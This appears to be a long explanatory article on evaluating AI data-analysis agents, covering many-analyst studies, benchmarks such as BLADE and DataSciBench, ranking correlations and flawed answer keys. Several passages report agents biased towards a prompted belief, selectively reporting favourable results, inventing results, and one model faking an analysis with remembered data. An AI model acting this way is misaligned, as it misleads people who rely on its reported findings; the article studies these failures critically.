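Documentation can make things worse if the agent applies a convention where it doesn't belong, as happened with the hint about corrupted IDs on DAB. In the retail document, "sales" means online sales unless the user specifies otherwise, so a manager who asked for "sales" and wanted the company-wide total would get too low a figure. Rules like this should therefore include which questions they apply to.

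A check can't enforce a definition that nobody has written down. If a manager asks for "customer lifetime value" and the company has never defined it, the agent should say so or ask what the manager means. Pillai found that even the strongest of four models didn't always do this.

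## What happens when more than one analysis is defensible?

There are several reasonable ways to analyse whether immigration weakens support for the welfare state, or whether football referees treat players differently because of their skin tone, and they can give different answers. Nobody can settle which analysis to use by writing down a definition, the way a company can settle what counts as an active customer.

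Pass rates from unit tests, DABstep or DAB are of little use here because they rely on each task having one right answer. If 1.2 and 1.4 are both defensible estimates, a test that accepts only 1.2 will fail some good analyses. To write a test that accepts both, somebody has to decide in advance which analyses are reasonable.

### One dataset, 29 answers

In a many-analyst study, independent analysts answer the same question from the same data. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether soccer referees are more likely to give red cards, which send a player off, to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players. The data covered 2,053 players from the top men's leagues of England, France, Germany and Spain, and every referee they had played under in their careers. Two people had rated the players' skin tone from photographs.

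The median odds ratio was 1.31, meaning the odds of a red card were 31% higher for the darkest-skinned players than for the lightest. The teams' estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect, one that chance alone would rarely produce, and nine did not.

The teams also used 21 different combinations of control variables, such as a player's position or league, and this choice can change the result. As an invented example, suppose defenders get a red card in 6 of every 1,000 matches and forwards in 2, whatever their skin tone. If 75% of dark-skinned players and 50% of light-skinned players are defenders, and the rest are forwards, the dark-skinned group gets 5 red cards per 1,000 matches and the light-skinned group gets 4. The odds ratio is about 1.25 if the analysis ignores position and exactly 1 if it controls for it.

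In this example, dark-skinned players get more red cards even though referees don't treat them differently. The 29 teams' question could be read as being about either red card counts or referees' treatment of players, so part of the spread in their results probably comes from teams answering different questions. Poor work is a less likely explanation, because neither the analysts' expertise nor their colleagues' ratings of each analysis accounted for the differences. The analysts' prior beliefs didn't account for them either.

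### Scoring an analysis without an answer key

Gu, Shang and colleagues (2024) used a similar exercise to build *BLADE*, a benchmark that accepts more than one answer. Each of its 12 research questions, including the one about red cards, comes with a dataset. Eleven experts analysed the data independently, then judged one another's decisions and extra ones that GPT-4 had suggested. Agreement was 75% on the experts' own data transformations but only 27% on GPT-4's. The 536 decisions that passed this review became the benchmark's reference.

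An agent has to submit three things, which the benchmark scores separately.

| Part of the analysis | Example from the red-card data | How BLADE compares it with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | control for how physically imposing a player is | a language model judges whether two descriptions mean the same |
| Transformations | calculate body mass index from height and weight | software compares the resulting columns and the steps behind them |
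| Statistical model | a logistic regression on those variables | a language model compares the type of model and the variables in it |

An agent can earn credit for some decisions but not others. Two of the researchers checked 615 of the language model's outputs and found 92% to 97% correct, depending on the task.

BLADE reports two main measures. Precision is the share of an agent's decisions that match the reference, averaged over runs. Coverage@10 is the share of the reference decisions that appear in at least one of ten runs. If the experts accept eight statistical models for a question and an agent submits the same acceptable one ten times, its precision and pass@10 would both be 100%, but its coverage@10 would be only 12.5%.

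The results are for 2024 models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most of the large models produced an analysis that ran and wasn't empty more than 60% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 96% of the time. But no model's precision reached 35% for statistical models or 60% for transformations. Coverage stayed below 13% for statistical models and below 27% for transformations. Crashes can't explain GPT-4o's low coverage, since nearly all its programs ran. Gu and colleagues found that the models tended to repeat a basic analysis, and that HumanEval scores were more weakly related to coverage than to precision.

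Letting a model explore the data in a notebook raised its coverage. But the overall score, which combines precision and coverage, rose for only three of the five models tested both with and without a notebook.

Low coverage isn't a fault in any single analysis, because the reference pools several people's decisions and one expert working alone wouldn't cover all of it either. Low coverage becomes a problem when somebody treats agreement between ten runs as confirmation, as with the repeated wrong answers on AA-AnalystAgent.

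### The same prompt, run ten times

Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, measured how much results vary when the request stays the same. They gave six models 12 years of public appointment records from New Brunswick, Canada. The models had to combine the files, identify reappointments, calculate a reappointment rate for each department and year, and test whether the rate depended on how many appointments a department made.

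Cui and Alexander tried two prompting methods and four settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are. They ran each combination ten times, for 480 attempts in total. Identical requests could produce different results, even at temperature zero. The estimated slope varied in size and sometimes in sign. Most runs agreed with a human analysis that there was no significant relationship, but a few could have led to the opposite conclusion.

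The programs differed from the human analysis mainly in how they prepared the data. For example, 1.5% of the records have no department. In pandas, a small setting decides what happens to them:

```python
records.groupby(["year", "org"])                  # drops records with no department
records.groupby(["year", "org"], dropna=False)    # keeps them as a group of their own
```

The regression has about 200 rows, one per department and year. The second version can add 12 more, one for each year, which may be enough to shift a slope that is close to zero. The model writes one version or the other by chance, but the prompt didn't specify which to use, and one more sentence would have done so. Other differences, such as leaving out whole files, look more like mistakes.

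The models in this experiment wrote their programs without seeing any results. Agents that inspect the data as they go might vary less.

Pass@k also doesn't suit research because, as Cui and Alexander point out, a finding that only one run in ten produces is poorly supported.

### Choices that change the answer

Disagreement between runs can come partly from chance and partly from choices that an analyst could defend. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 Claude Code agents analyse ten years of trading in a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index. Each agent independently tested six hypotheses, including one about whether trading volume had changed.

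Agents that measured volume in dollars typically found that it grew by 6.1% a year, while agents that counted shares typically found that it fell by 4.6%. Both results can be true of the same market. If investors trade 100 shares at $200 in one year and 60 shares at $500 in a later year, the number of shares falls by 40% but the dollar value rises by 50%.

This one choice explained 95% of the variation in the agents' estimates of the change in volume. The middle half of all the estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points, but among agents that had made the same choice it spanned no more than 0.25 points. Chance therefore affected the estimates mostly through which measure an agent picked. For the hypothesis about market efficiency, no single choice explained more than 17% of the variation, and agents that made the same main choice could still differ about as much as the whole group.

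The agents' choices also depended on the model. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the agents on Claude Sonnet 4.6 used one family of measures, while all the agents on Claude Opus 4.6 used another. Of 35 agents on OpenAI's models, 34 counted volume in shares. A company that switches models could get a different answer to the same question without deciding to change its method.

Gao and Xiao then gave each agent a written review by another AI agent. In their revisions, 42% of the agents changed their measure, but the spread of results stayed almost the same. Next the agents saw the five top-rated reports, and many copied them. For trading volume, 87% of the agents that had measured it in dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. Agreement between agents that have read each other's work is therefore poor evidence that they are right.

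### When the agent has a preferred answer

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents opposing beliefs about four questions: how immigration affects support for the welfare state, whether coffee is good for health, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether gut bacteria affect body weight. Each prompt stated one belief in a short paragraph and then told the agent to analyse the data rigorously. The agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds and chose one of the 100 to report. There were 20 runs for each of the eight beliefs, which produced 160 reports.

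On all four questions, the reports leaned towards the belief in the prompt. For immigration, the gap between the two groups of agents was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views who analysed the same survey data.

The gap was close to zero in the first round, grew as the agents decided what to try next, and grew again when they picked a result to report. In one pair of runs, both agents got nearly the same negative estimate. The anti-immigration agent noted it as a consistent finding, while the pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries were distorting it and added more controls. Adding the controls was reasonable, but an analyst who does so only after an unwelcome result will produce a biased report.

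In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) studied the same immigration question and found no such effect. They ran Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex 20 times each with a neutral prompt and 20 times each with a prompt that included an anti-immigration belief, and the average estimates barely differed between the two prompts.

The difference between the studies probably comes from what they measured. Miao and colleagues compared the one result that each agent chose to report, whereas Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the estimates in a run (about 53 for Claude Code). Alizadeh and colleagues also compared a prompt that expressed a belief with a neutral one, which should give a smaller gap than comparing two opposing beliefs.

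An explicit instruction had a much larger effect. When Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis, Claude Code declared the hypothesis supported in 18 of 20 runs, up from two. Its estimates barely changed. Most of these runs had no stated rule for what would count as support, so the agent could reach either conclusion. Codex's count rose only from three to five.

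Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, found the same pattern in nearly 5,000 runs with four models and three datasets, including the red-card data. They specified in advance which quantity to estimate, so that agents couldn't disagree simply by answering different questions. The conclusions still varied widely.

Telling an agent that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made only a modest difference. But agents told to find the strongest possible support, by any means, declared the hypothesis supported more often than sceptical agents did, by 34 to 66 percentage points depending on the dataset.

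### Telling a choice from a mistake

Two runs can give different results because of chance, a defensible choice or an error in one of them, and each cause needs a different response.

| Cause | Typical sign | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | identical requests give different results | run the analysis several times |
| Defensible choice | results cluster around options that the question leaves open | specify the option, or report the result for each |
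| Error | the report doesn't match the code, or the method can't answer the question | correct the run or discard it |

It can be hard to tell whether an unusual method is a defensible choice or an error. Bertran and colleagues had a language model audit the full record of every run, and 67% passed. Common reasons for failure were invented results, missing measures of uncertainty and estimates of the wrong quantity. The audit rejected more than half of the runs with instructions to seek support for the hypothesis, compared with 21% to 23% of the others. Excluding the rejected runs reduced the effect of those instructions but didn't remove it.

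Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both the auditor and one of the four analysts, and its runs had the lowest rejection rate, at 18%. It may have been the best analyst, or it may have audited work resembling its own more leniently.

Miao and colleagues avoided this problem by using a model from a different company as the reviewer. That model found no major error in 86% of the reports. People with doctoral-level training in statistics then reviewed 40 of the analyses, with three reviewers for each, and a majority passed 31 (78%). The human reviewers agreed with one another only weakly, so even experts differ on which choices are defensible and which are mistakes. The human reviewers saw a summary of the reported analysis but not the other 99 models, so they couldn't tell whether the agent had picked the most convenient one.

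A test with a known answer exposes errors better. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) shuffled each column separately in 11 of BLADE's datasets, which destroys any real relationship between the columns. A confident "yes" on such data is nearly always a mistake. For each question, they ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex 100 times on the real data and 100 times on shuffled data, with small changes that shouldn't matter, such as adding irrelevant columns. The agent answered on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes).

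For five datasets, the answers on real data clearly leaned towards yes and were easy to distinguish from those on shuffled data. The other six datasets didn't support a yes. In five of them, the average answer was no. In the sixth, about Californian schools, the average leaned slightly towards yes, at just above 50, but the answers overlapped too much with those from shuffled data. But all 11 datasets produced a yes in some runs, so a user who ran the agent once could have got an unsupported yes on any of the six.

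When the agent said yes to shuffled data, it had sometimes misunderstood statistical significance and at other times had tried several tests and trusted the most favourable one. Asking a second agent how stable the conclusions were didn't help much. Its estimates of how often a rerun would give a higher answer correlated with the actual frequency at only 0.34 on real data and 0.18 on shuffled data.

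However, an analysis can pass the shuffling test without answering the question asked. In the example of the defenders and forwards, an analysis that ignored position would find a real difference between the groups and pass, even if the question was whether referees are biased.

### An old ambiguity and a new price

One way to read these experiments is that agents have inherited a difficulty that human analysts already had. Rewolinski and colleagues had three data scientists score the 29 human reports on red cards on the same scale as the agent's answers. They read 76% of the human reports as a yes, compared with 86% of the agent's. (The human figure corresponds to 22 reports, two more than found a significant effect, so even deciding what a report concludes takes some judgment.)

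The similarity is weaker evidence because the red-card study is famous, and in early trials some of Bertran and colleagues' agents recited its published findings instead of analysing the data. But the agents in Gao and Xiao's experiment also disagreed mostly over the choices that divide human researchers, such as which measure of volume to use.

The agents don't reproduce the full range of human approaches, though. All 150 of Gao and Xiao's agents fitted a trend line. None calculated relative changes, although 58% of the human teams in a similar study did. The wording of the agents' instructions may explain part of this difference.

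The other reading concerns the time and money these studies take. That human study took 343 researchers and the equivalent of 27 years of work. Gao and Xiao's experiment cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours, and each run by Miao and colleagues cost about $1.68 and took 15 minutes.

Cheap runs make selective reporting easy. With the neutral prompt, Claude Code supported the immigration hypothesis in 10% of Alizadeh and colleagues' runs. At that rate, someone seeking support for it who ran the agent ten times would have a 65% chance of getting at least one favourable report. The ten runs would cost about $17 at Miao and colleagues' price. This is the same calculation as pass@10, but with a misleading result counted as a success.

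The low price also makes it practical to measure how much a conclusion depends on the analyst's choices. Gao and Xiao built a system in which one agent lists the possible choices in a published study, another rules out invalid ones, and a third runs the remaining combinations. They applied it to ten papers, at $28 to $96 each. The direction of the published effect usually held, but the share of analyses that found a statistically significant effect in that direction ranged from 0% to 78%, depending on the paper and outcome.

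These shares depend heavily on which choices the agents accepted as valid. For three papers, the checking agent rejected the authors' main choice, and other experts might agree with the authors.

Miao and colleagues propose a single number, the m-value, for how unusual a reported result is among the analyses that somebody could have run:

$$m = 2 \times \min(\text{share of results at or below it},\ \text{share at or above it})$$

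Miao and colleagues collected 4,392 analyses of the immigration question that had passed review. If 66 of these gave a result at least as high as the reported one, the m-value would be 2 × 66/4,392, or 0.03. About 5% of results drawn at random from the collection would have an m-value below 0.05. Among the results that human researchers had reported, 13.5% did, which the team considers a sign of selective reporting.

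That conclusion is less certain than the arithmetic, because about a fifth of the human analyses used types of statistical model that the agents never tried. Some human results may look extreme only because the agents' analyses covered too narrow a range.

The two readings are compatible. The ambiguity is old, but one person can now run 100 analyses in a day and show only one of them. Those runs can reveal how much the results vary, but only if readers can see all of them. Bertran and colleagues therefore want analysts to publish their prompts along with their code and data, and to report the results of alternative analyses. Even a complete record would contain only the approaches that the agents tried, and Gao and Xiao's 150 agents all missed one that most of the human teams had used.

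## Do models that lead on programming tests also lead on data analysis?

Models are hard to rank on questions with several defensible answers. But when the answers can be graded, researchers can run the same models on a programming test and a data-analysis benchmark and compare the rankings.

Rankings on programming tests and on data analysis mostly agree when the models differ widely in ability. When models have similar programming scores, as the leading ones now often do, those scores are a poor predictor of which model will analyse data best.

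### An early warning about HumanEval

In 2023 the developers of StarCoder, an open code-writing model, compared it with other models on HumanEval, MBPP and DS-1000, the test of short data-science snippets. They reported that scores on the first two tests don't always correlate with scores on the third, as the DS-1000 team had already found. For example, they wrote that CodeGen-Mono, another open model, slightly outperformed the StarCoder models on HumanEval and MBPP but did much worse on DS-1000.

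The scores they published don't support this example:

| Model | HumanEval | MBPP | DS-1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 18.0% | 35.0% | 5.7% |
| CodeGen-Mono | 29.3% | 35.3% | 11.7% |
| StarCoderBase | 30.4% | 49.0% | 23.8% |
| code-cushman-001 | 33.5% | 45.9% | 18.1% |
| StarCoder | 33.6% | 52.7% | 26.0% |

CodeGen-Mono scored below both StarCoder models on all three tests. These five models rank in the same order on MBPP as on DS-1000, and the rank correlation between HumanEval and DS-1000 is 0.9.

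HumanEval scores were much worse at predicting the size of the gaps between models on DS-1000 than at predicting their ranking. CodeGen-Mono was only 1.1 points behind StarCoderBase on HumanEval but scored less than half as much on DS-1000. OpenAI's code-cushman-001 was level with StarCoder on HumanEval but 8 points behind it on DS-1000. The warning was therefore right about score levels, although the example got the models' ranking wrong.

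DS-1000 is fairly close to HumanEval in style. BLADE, which accepts several defensible analyses, is a harder case. BLADE compares nine models' results with their published HumanEval scores. Most of its measures rose with HumanEval scores, but coverage of the experts' decisions rose less clearly than precision did.

Some models departed from the pattern. Gemini 1.5 Pro had higher precision than its HumanEval score would suggest, while a small CodeLlama model, which Meta trained specially for code, did consistently worse than expected. CodeLlama did poorly both at writing programs and on multiple-choice questions about which variables and transformations to use. DeepSeek-Coder, the other specialized coding model, also did poorly on the multiple-choice questions.

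BLADE suggests that training teaches models to get one solution right, which doesn't help them find several. The link between HumanEval scores and coverage may also be weak simply because coverage was low for every model, which left little difference between models to predict.

### Two ways to measure agreement

Researchers usually report one of two correlation coefficients. Pearson's coefficient measures how closely the scores on two tests follow a straight line. If a model scores x on one test and y on the other, and a bar marks the average over all models, then

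$$r = \frac{\sum (x-\bar{x})(y-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x-\bar{x})^2 \, \sum (y-\bar{y})^2}}$$

Spearman's coefficient, the rank correlation, applies the same formula to the models' ranks. When no two models tie, it simplifies to

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks.

The two coefficients can differ a lot. Here are invented scores for five models:

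| Model | Programming test | Analysis test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 |
| B | 50 | 44 |
| C | 52 | 42 |
| D | 54 | 40 |
| E | 90 | 80 |

Pearson's coefficient is 0.99 because A and E are so far from the rest that a line through them fits all five points well. Spearman's is only 0.6 because B and D swap places between the two rankings. Either figure would badly mislead a buyer choosing among only B, C and D. For those three, data-analysis scores fall as programming scores rise, and both coefficients are −1.

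### The most direct comparison

*DataSciBench* (Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and many small open models, on 222 prompts about cleaning, exploring, plotting and modelling data. Each model attempted each prompt ten times, and 519 test cases checked the results.

When the researchers plotted these results against HumanEval scores, the models fell into two groups. One group did well on both tests, while the other had clearly mismatched scores. The correlations with two broader programming tests were nevertheless high:

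| Programming test | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 0.853 | 0.673 |
| BigCodeBench | 0.823 | 0.808 |

The gap between the two LiveCodeBench figures could come from a few very strong or very weak models, as in the invented example. DataSciBench included both kinds, with GPT-4o succeeding 66.3% of the time and the largest CodeLlama model 0.9%.

An obvious problem with comparing DataSciBench to BigCodeBench is that three quarters of DataSciBench's prompts (167 of 222) are BigCodeBench tasks that the researchers rewrote to name input and output files.

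This overlap matters less than one might expect. Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues (2026) report the two parts separately in an updated version of the paper. GPT-4o succeeded on 81.6% of the BigCodeBench prompts but only 19.8% of the other 55. The rules for success differ between the parts, so the exact size of this drop doesn't mean much.

The order of the models changed far less than their scores. The rank correlation between the two parts of DataSciBench is 0.88, both across the 25 models with results for each part and among the ten that did best on the BigCodeBench prompts. A version of DataSciBench without the BigCodeBench tasks would probably have ranked the models similarly.

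However, both parts use the same harness, and many of the other prompts also specify choices that an analyst would normally have to make. One prompt gives the model a sales table with instructions to fill missing revenue with the median, replace values outside the 1st and 99th percentiles with those percentiles, and save the table under a given name after each step. In a real sales table, an extreme value might be a typing error or the company's biggest order. Other prompts leave more choices to the model, such as an instruction to fill in people's missing weights "reasonably" from their height and region.

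DataSciBench is therefore good evidence that programming scores predict how models rank on well-specified data-science programming tasks. It provides much less evidence about whether those scores predict how well models find the right data or choose a definition.

### Some mismatches are about format

A model can do badly on DataSciBench without being bad at analysis. OpenAI's o1-mini, which was known for its reasoning, succeeded only 29.8% of the time, well below the older GPT-4 Turbo at 51.9%. Zhang and colleagues read its answers and found that it often divided a task into sensible steps but then didn't save the required results. It also called functions that didn't exist and guessed column names.

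The harness also requires a plan in a fixed, machine-readable format. The researchers checked nine examples by hand and found that a 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama model got the format wrong in six. They attribute the 34-billion-parameter version's score of 0.9% to the same weakness. The 13-billion-parameter version scored 10.5%.

These failures matter to anyone who wants an agent to run unattended. But a small change to the harness might fix some of them, whereas changing the format would not help a model that had misunderstood the question. The mismatch between some models' HumanEval and DataSciBench scores may therefore reflect how well they follow instructions more than how well they analyze data.

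A model's rank can also depend on the measure used. GLM-4.6, a Z.ai model added in the 2026 version of *DataSciBench*, ranks second of 26 by success rate, almost level with GPT-4o, but ninth by the benchmark's combined score. The combined score depends mainly on how many steps a model completes, and a step that succeeds without meeting all the requirements earns only half credit.

A high rank correlation doesn't rule out a fall like this. If one model drops seven places in a list of 26 and the seven models below it each move up one place, the sum of squared rank differences is 49 + 7 = 56, and the rank correlation is still 0.98.

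The correlations with LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench are the same to three decimals in both versions of the paper, so they probably leave out the three added models and cover only models from 2024 and earlier.

### Why the correlation shrinks among similar models

The problem with B, C and D in the invented example is called range restriction. A correlation weakens when the comparison covers only models with similar scores, because the differences in ability are then small compared with everything else that affects a score. The relationship between the two abilities may still be the same.

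The size of the effect is easy to estimate if the scores scatter evenly around a straight line. Let r be the correlation across all models, and let u be the standard deviation of the programming scores in the narrower group divided by their standard deviation in the full group. The correlation in the narrower group is then

$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

With a correlation of 0.85 across all models, a group with a quarter of the full spread would have a correlation of only 0.37.

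Real scores show the same effect. Nie and colleagues tested 13 set-ups on DAEval's short questions and DABstep's hard tasks. The table shows how the correlation between the two sets of scores changes as the group of set-ups gets narrower.

| Set-ups compared | DAEval scores | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 | 50.6% to 92.8% | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Without the two small Qwen models | 82.3% to 92.8% | 0.32 | 0.31 |
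| The five that scored above 90% | 90.6% to 92.8% | 0.02 | −0.10 |

Leaving out the two small models lowers the correlation from 0.61 to 0.32. It also reduces the standard deviation of the DAEval scores from 12.5 points to 3.5. The formula for range restriction predicts that this narrower spread would lower the correlation to about 0.21, so range restriction is more than enough to explain the drop.

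The correlation almost disappears in the last row. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both scored about 92% on DAEval, with GPT-4o ahead by half a percentage point, but GPT-4o solved only 7.4% of the hard DABstep tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 37.0%.

These figures illustrate how saturation weakens a test's predictions, a problem that is more severe for HumanEval. They don't measure how well HumanEval itself predicts anything, because DAEval is a data-analysis test.

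The figures are also rough. If the 11 larger set-ups were a random sample, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.35 to 0.77. The set-ups aren't quite independent either, because GPT-5.1 appears twice with different reasoning settings.

Results from the same 11 set-ups weakly suggest that the saturated test is the main problem. Nie and colleagues also ran these set-ups on DSBio's biology tasks. DSBio scores correlate at 0.24 with DAEval scores but at 0.55 with scores on the hard DABstep tasks, even though DABstep covers card fees and DSBio covers gene activity. With so few set-ups, this difference could easily be chance. If it is real, a hard test in one field may predict performance in another field better than an easy test of general data skills does.

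### The case for one general ability

Studies of many benchmarks at once provide a strong argument that programming scores should predict performance on data analysis. If one underlying ability drives nearly all scores, a model that leads on programming will tend to lead on everything else, including tasks nobody has tested.

The usual method is principal component analysis. It first puts all the tests on a common scale, then looks for the weighted average of them that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. This average is the first principal component. If k tests all correlate with one another at r, its share of the variation is

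$$\frac{1 + (k-1)r}{k}$$

A large first component is therefore mostly another way of saying that the tests correlate strongly.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, applied this method to 12 benchmarks from Artificial Analysis' July 2026 leaderboard. Ninety-six configurations, each a model with a particular reasoning setting, had a score on every test. Every pair of tests was positively correlated, with an average rank correlation of 0.79. With k = 12, the formula gives a first component of about 81%, close to the 79.4% Zhu found.

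Other studies have found similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for 75% of the variation in scores across ten benchmarks and 156 models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews an earlier study that put the figure at 65.6%.

Models that score well on HumanEval also tend to score well on other tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) analysed the scores of 19 models on HumanEval and four tests of general knowledge, mathematics and science. The first component accounted for 90% of the variation, and HumanEval contributed to it about as much as the other tests did.

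Some researchers give each model a single number. Zhu cites a 2025 study by Ho and colleagues that placed 179 models on one scale using 38 benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is based on the same idea.

Zhu also tested how well such a number predicts scores on other tests. The leaderboard includes four tests that resemble paid work: Terminal-Bench, two tests of agents that use tools, and GDPval, which compares the quality of models' work on professional tasks. Zhu hid the scores for each of these in turn and predicted them from the other 11 benchmarks. A simple average of the 11 accounted for 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and a prediction based on three factors accounted for 81%.

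This is strong evidence that a good general model will usually be good at a new kind of task. None of the 12 benchmarks is dedicated to data analysis, but analysis is probably at least somewhat related to some of them.

### What the general factor leaves out

Range restriction is a problem again for a buyer choosing between two leading models. In Zhu's test, predictions were typically off by 0.47 standard deviations. If the errors for two models are independent, the predicted difference between them is typically off by about 0.67 standard deviations. If the errors are also normally distributed, a model predicted to lead by half a standard deviation would actually trail nearly a quarter of the time. For a predicted lead of a tenth of a standard deviation, the prediction would be little better than chance.

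Much of the general factor also reflects progress over time. Developers improve their models at many things at once, so a new model tends to beat an old one on every test. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in Zhu's main factor. When Zhu adjusted the scores for release date, the factor's share of the variation common to the tests fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the uncertainty is large enough that the true change could be zero. A correlation that depends on comparing old models with new ones is little help in choosing between two models released in the same month.

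Krakauer found a weaker general factor among newer models. On four tests, including HumanEval, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation in scores among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among four models from September 2024 on. Krakauer interprets this as a sign that models are becoming more specialized.

That may be right, but with only four models, the first component must account for at least a third of the variation even if the scores are random. Saturation would also produce a fall, because the newest models had similarly high scores on the older tests. With data like these, it is hard to tell whether specialization or the narrow range of scores caused the fall.

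The evidence for separate abilities is better within programming itself. Kumarappan and colleagues divided DevBench, their code-completion benchmark, into six kinds of task and compared the scores of nine recent models in six programming languages. The rank correlation between two kinds of task averaged only 0.44.

The ability to use library functions correctly had a correlation of just 0.16 with the ability to work out the purpose of the surrounding code, including its business rules. Analysts need both, but HumanEval tests very little of the second.

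These correlations probably understate the true ones. Each score comes from only 50 tasks, so it could shift by several points by chance, and this random variation weakens correlations. The nine models are also closer in ability than those on Zhu's leaderboard, which tends to weaken correlations too. But chance affects every pair of tasks, and some pairs still correlated much more strongly, at up to 0.74.

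### Can current coding agents' scores do better?

None of these studies correlates scores on a current coding-agent test, such as Terminal-Bench, with scores on a data-analysis benchmark. For leading models, that comparison would now be more useful than one using standard programming tests.

Zhu's results offer some indirect evidence. When Zhu split the date-adjusted scores into three factors, both versions of Terminal-Bench were closely tied to the same factor as GDPval, while SciCode, a test of scientific programming, was tied more closely to a factor for academic knowledge. The link between Terminal-Bench and GDPval would make sense, because an agent on Terminal-Bench has to explore, act and respond to what it finds, as it would in much professional work. Data analysis also requires this, so Terminal-Bench may be a better guide to it than a test like HumanEval.

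The split into three factors is only suggestive, because the statistical rule Zhu chose in advance supported a single factor and the three factors correlated strongly with one another.

A single coding-agent test may also not be enough to predict how models rank on data analysis. In OpenAI's September results, DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 4.0 ranked six leading models in almost unrelated orders, so at least one of the two tests must be a poor guide to that ranking.

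A direct comparison should now be possible because one firm, Artificial Analysis, has tested models on both kinds of task. It introduced AA-AnalystAgent the month after Zhu's snapshot, and its leaderboard already included Terminal-Bench. A useful analysis would report separate correlations for recent leading models and for all models, since the correlation across all models could be high even if the one among leading models were close to zero.

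## How far can the data-analysis benchmarks themselves be trusted?

Wrong official answers mostly make models look worse at data analysis than they are, while questions that models can answer without the data make them look better. The choice of harness can push a score either way, and training on questions like a benchmark's own can raise a score without making the model better at other data analysis.

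### Questions that don't need the data

Nie and colleagues gave models the questions from three data benchmarks but withheld the data files. Accuracy fell by 86.8% relative to its usual level on DAEval, so most of its questions require the data. But it fell by only 44.4% on DiscoveryBench, which tests data-driven scientific discovery, and by 40.5% on QRData.

A question is shortcut-solvable if models can answer it without opening the data. One QRData question asks whether the variable `smoke` in a dataset is numerical or categorical, which a model can answer from the name alone. Another asks which group of migraine patients was more often free of pain after acupuncture. A model given this question searched the disk for data files and found none. It then wrote a program that looks like an analysis, but all the data in it came from the model's memory of a well-known textbook example (10 of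 43 treated patients and 2 of 46 others). The program calculated the two percentages, and the model answered correctly.

Nie and colleagues ran five leading models without the data files and removed any question that at least three of them answered correctly. On QRData, this lowered the accuracy of every model they compared, by up to about 21% in relative terms, with the largest drops among small open models.

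The filter is useful but rough. If five models guess independently on a question with three options, at least three of them will be right 21% of the time, so the filter would drop about a fifth of such questions even if none had a shortcut. It also keeps questions that two of the five models can answer from memory. A model that can answer without the data may still use the data when it has them. Part of the fall in accuracy therefore probably comes from removing easy questions rather than from exposing models that skipped the analysis.

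Shortcuts are less of a risk when the answer is a calculated number and the data are new. DABstep's fees and merchants are invented, for example, so general knowledge helps little. An agent with internet access might still find the answers, so Ma and colleagues cut off the network when they ran DAB.

### Wrong answer keys

Many benchmarks test whether a model can turn a question into a database query. The scoring program runs the model's query and a human-written reference query, then compares the results. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) audited two of these benchmarks. An AI agent examined each question and its reference query. SQL experts then checked everything the agent flagged and looked for similar mistakes elsewhere.

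They found errors in 263 of 498 questions (52.8%) in Mini-Dev, a subset of BIRD, and in 76 of 121 (62.8%) in Spider 2.0-Snow. The Spider 2.0-Snow figure covers only the questions with public reference queries. It is based on a version from August 2025, which the benchmark's developers have since updated. This table sorts the errors by type, with examples from BIRD. A question can have more than one type of error.

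| Type of error | Example | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| The query doesn't match the question | the question excludes the end points of a range, but the query includes them | 77 | 37 |
| The query misreads the data | it sorts lap times as text, so 2:05 counts as slower than 11:00 | 152 | 44 |
| The domain knowledge is wrong | it treats "K-12", which includes kindergarten, as grades 1 to 12 | 28 | 9 |
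| The question is ambiguous | "doctor's diagnosis" could mean a column in either of two tables | 78 | 18 |

The most common error in both benchmarks was misreading the data. The human-written answer keys contained the same kinds of silent error that data agents make, such as duplicates left in after joining two tables.

The share of wrong marks can be lower than the 52.8% error rate, because a faulty query can still return the right result, and a model may happen to interpret an ambiguous question as its author did. To measure how the errors affect scores, Jin and Zhu drew 100 questions at random from BIRD's full development set, corrected the 48 that needed it, and ran 16 systems on both versions.

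On average, 16.4 answers per system changed from wrong to right and 8.0 from right to wrong, a net gain of 8.4 points. One system, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81%. For 12 of the questions where it gained, only the reference query had changed, and CHESS's original query had been right for 11 of them. Other gains came partly from clearer questions, so not all the gains show that the old marking was unfair.

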